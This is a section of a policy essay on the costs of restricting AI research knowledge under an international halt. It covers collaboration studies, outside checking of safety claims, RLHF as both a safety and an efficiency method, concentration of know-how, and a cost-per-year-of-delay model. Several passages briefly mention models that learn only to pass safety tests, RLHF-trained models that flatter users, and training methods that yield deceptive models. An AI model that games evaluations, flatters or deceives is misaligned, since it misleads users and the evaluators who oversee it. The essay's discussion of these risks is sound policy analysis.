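A restriction that hurts the parties might still be worthwhile if it hurts a non-party more. The studies disagree about whether this one did. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among scientists in China who had relied on American research. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese scientists who had American co-authors with those who had European ones. Citations to the first group's work fell by 6%, and its papers in top journals by about 9%. By their rough estimate, China would have published 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had continued.

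Both findings could be right, because losing a co-author is different from losing access to a paper. Chinese scientists who had mostly read American work carried on as before, since they could still read American journals, but those who had worked with Americans lost partners they could not easily replace. This fits what sociologists and chipmakers have learned about tacit knowledge.

The restriction was a poor way to slow a rival. Aghion and colleagues note that the loss per affected scientist was similar in both countries, and that China's upward trend continued.

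How much of this would carry over to AI depends on who joins the agreement. If the United States and China both joined, they might work together more than they do now. Their researchers would then lose colleagues from among the quarter of NeurIPS authors who work in other countries. If China stayed outside, American AI could lose more than the life sciences did, because a large share of its leading researchers trained in China. Frontier companies rarely write papers with foreign laboratories, so the loss would mainly affect their hiring. China's exit controls might have a similar effect on Chinese companies.

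### Checking claims and sharing safety research

Published methods let outsiders find mistakes. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, for example, corrected a mistake in measurements that OpenAI had published in 2020. If OpenAI had kept those measurements secret, the mistake might have lasted longer. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI recovered data from a graph in the Chinchilla paper and showed that one of its three estimates of the best balance between network size and training data was wrong.

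Under a halt, an uncorrected mistake about efficiency would do no harm and might even help, but one about whether a model is safe could be disastrous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets, but warns that limited disclosure makes AI harder for independent researchers and governments to study. The problem is worst for models that companies use only internally.

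*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the conference should demand evidence that others can check. It considers the objection that the most important tests, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, are too dangerous to release. It answers that somebody must still scrutinise the evidence, or the company must narrow its claim.

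Secret training methods make such scrutiny harder, because a reviewer who doesn't know how a company trained its model can't easily tell whether the model learned to behave well or only to pass the test. The parties could give selected outsiders access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work with several companies might carry tacit knowledge from one to another. It suggests technical, legal and physical safeguards, though companies may lack staff with the time and experience to run them. Vetting every evaluator as strictly as an employee would reduce leaks but leave fewer people able to check the companies.

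#### When a safety method is also an efficiency method

Some safety research could not be published without revealing efficiency know-how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write in code. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

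A board that withheld methods according to how much computation they saved would have had good reason to withhold reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shaped most later chatbots. Academics would then have known much less about the technique, including its tendency to produce models that flatter their users.

Secrecy can keep others from learning that their methods are unsafe, as happened in cryptography. IBM and the NSA were keeping an attack called differential cryptanalysis secret when engineers in Japan published a cipher called FEAL in 1987. Biham and Shamir later used the attack to break several versions of FEAL. An AI laboratory that kept secret why a training method produced deceptive models could likewise leave others to use the method without knowing the danger.

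The parties could share safety results through a closed channel. The American government tried to set one up for the H5N1 papers and failed. Even a working channel would exclude most students and independent researchers, who have done a good deal of safety research.

A halt would reduce this cost by giving safety researchers more time to study each model. They now have to keep up with new models every few months, and many of their findings go out of date. If models stopped changing, outsiders could study the existing open-weight ones for years without secret methods. Their findings would probably apply to many of the better-guarded closed models, though perhaps not all.

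### Who would hold the knowledge

Secrecy tends to favour organisations that already know a lot. Gross found that wartime secrecy affected large firms less, and suggests that established companies may even benefit when newcomers can't build on existing inventions. Li and colleagues found that switching topics protected the funding of senior scientists but not of junior ones.

No comparable study exists for AI, so the likely effect of restriction is a matter of judgement. A few companies would keep the methods they have, and new companies could no longer learn enough from papers to compete with them. The established companies could then charge higher prices, and governments would have fewer independent experts to consult. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods would weaken the established companies' advantage.

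A government office that collected every accidental discovery would eventually know about methods that no company had. It would be an obvious target for spies, and its own government might be tempted to use the methods for weapons or surveillance. Aschenbrenner's proposal to guard AI research like a military secret would make this temptation stronger.

Secrecy would hurt states with few chips the most, because they have the most to gain from efficient methods. Suppose a university in a poor country wants to train a model for local languages with 10^23 FLOP. Training would cost about $56,000 at the chip speeds the MIRI draft assumes and $2 per H100-hour. If methods became 3× more efficient each year and remained public, an equally good model would cost about $6,200 two years later. If the parties withheld half the progress, it would cost about $18,700.

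Poorer states could still use existing open models, and the parties could offer them cheap access to better ones. However, a university that rents a model from a foreign company depends on that company's prices and government. Restriction would also hurt some states that have no intention of building dangerous AI, which may make them harder to persuade to join the agreement.

### The objection to regulating ideas

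*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers restricting information as a possible replacement for limiting computation. Caputo wrote it when some researchers thought that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. If new ideas became the main source of progress, a government could try to control their spread. One attraction of this approach is that it would regulate developers and leave ordinary users alone.

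Caputo rejects restricting the spread of know-how as a main strategy, arguing that it probably wouldn't work for long and that its drawbacks would be too great. Officials would struggle to know which ideas to control, and making researchers register possible breakthroughs would burden them for an uncertain benefit. Other laboratories can often reproduce a result from very little information, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI announced o1. The power to decide which ideas people may share would also be easy to abuse. Caputo would therefore restrict information only in "extremely narrow and dangerous domains".

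The argument that restriction sacrifices benefits is weaker against a halt than against ordinary regulation. Caputo assumes that governments want AI to keep advancing safely, so lost innovation is simply a drawback. Parties to a halt would have decided that some of that innovation was too dangerous. They could also leave applied research alone, as the MIRI draft mostly does. A hospital could still use an existing model to read scans, though it would miss out on cheaper and better ones.

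The argument about abuse is just as strong under a halt, and perhaps stronger, because the controls might last for decades. An official who can declare a training method secret could use that power to protect a favoured company or silence a critic. *The Progressive* wanted to publish its article on the hydrogen bomb to challenge government secrecy. Courts and published rules would reduce the danger, but a court can't easily review a decision when the reasons for it are secret.

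Caputo also suggests that governments might use patent buyouts, paying inventors for the rights to their inventions. This would reward researchers who gave up a dangerous method without forcing them to hide it from the state. An ordinary patent makes the invention public, though, so the government would have to buy the method before the patent office published it.

Some advocates of regulation deny that it slows innovation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules can attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. This is a reasonable defence of safety rules, but not of secrecy. Emissions standards set a result for carmakers to achieve and left engineers free to learn from one another, whereas restrictions on know-how would prevent that learning.

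### Cost per year of delay

The four controls can be compared by how much research the parties give up for each year by which they delay a non-party. Suppose a control costs the affected scientists a share *c* of their output for as long as it lasts, and withholds a share *w* of all progress from a non-party with a constant stock of chips. If the non-party would otherwise need *L* years, it now needs *L*/(1 − *w*). By then the scientists have lost *cL*/(1 − *w*) years' worth of output, and the parties have gained *wL*/(1 − *w*) years. Dividing the loss by the gain leaves

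cost per year of delay = *c*/*w*

The research output that the parties lose per year of delay does not depend on the length of the lag. If a control reduces their output by 10% and withholds half of progress from a non-party, they lose 0.2 years of output for each year of delay. If it withheld only 5% of progress, they would lose two years of output per year of delay. They lose more if the non-party also adds chips, for example 30% more per year of delay when its computation doubles every year and methods improve 10× a year.

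The table applies this to each control on its own. Every entry in the last column is a judgement, because the measured losses come from other fields and periods and nobody has measured what share of AI progress any control would withhold.

| Control | Output lost by affected scientists | Progress withheld | Years of output lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory secrecy | 10% (judgement: Aschenbrenner's figure) | 50% (judgement, based on Mertens and colleagues) | 0.2 |
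| Holding back publications | 30% (measured: Iaria and colleagues) | 25% (judgement) | 1.2 |
| Classification and export law | 15% (measured: Gross, using citations as a rough substitute for output) | 10% (judgement) | 1.5 |
| Limits on movement | 10% (measured: Jia and colleagues, using citations) | 5% (judgement) | 2.0 |

Laboratory secrecy has the smallest estimated effect on the parties' research, mainly because companies already keep so much secret for commercial reasons and so already bear part of the loss. But the 10% figure is a guess, and working under RAND's strictest security level might slow research far more. If it halved the researchers' output, the parties would lose a full year of research for each year of delay gained, almost as much as they would lose by holding back publications.

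The figure for publications is probably too high for an agreement among many states. Scientists in 1914 lost access to nearly all recent work from the other camp, but parties to an agreement could keep exchanging papers among themselves, though some might leak. The figure for movement could be too low, because one returning researcher may bring home more knowledge than a visa policy keeps out.

Parties to a halt should also exclude the research they meant to stop when they count lost output. If that research made up half of the lost output, every figure in the last column would fall by half.

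The controls also affect one another. Export law on its own keeps little know-how from outside states, but the threat of prison may deter a laboratory's staff from selling its methods. Limits on movement may be justified for the few people who know a complete training recipe, though they would be very burdensome if applied to a whole profession.
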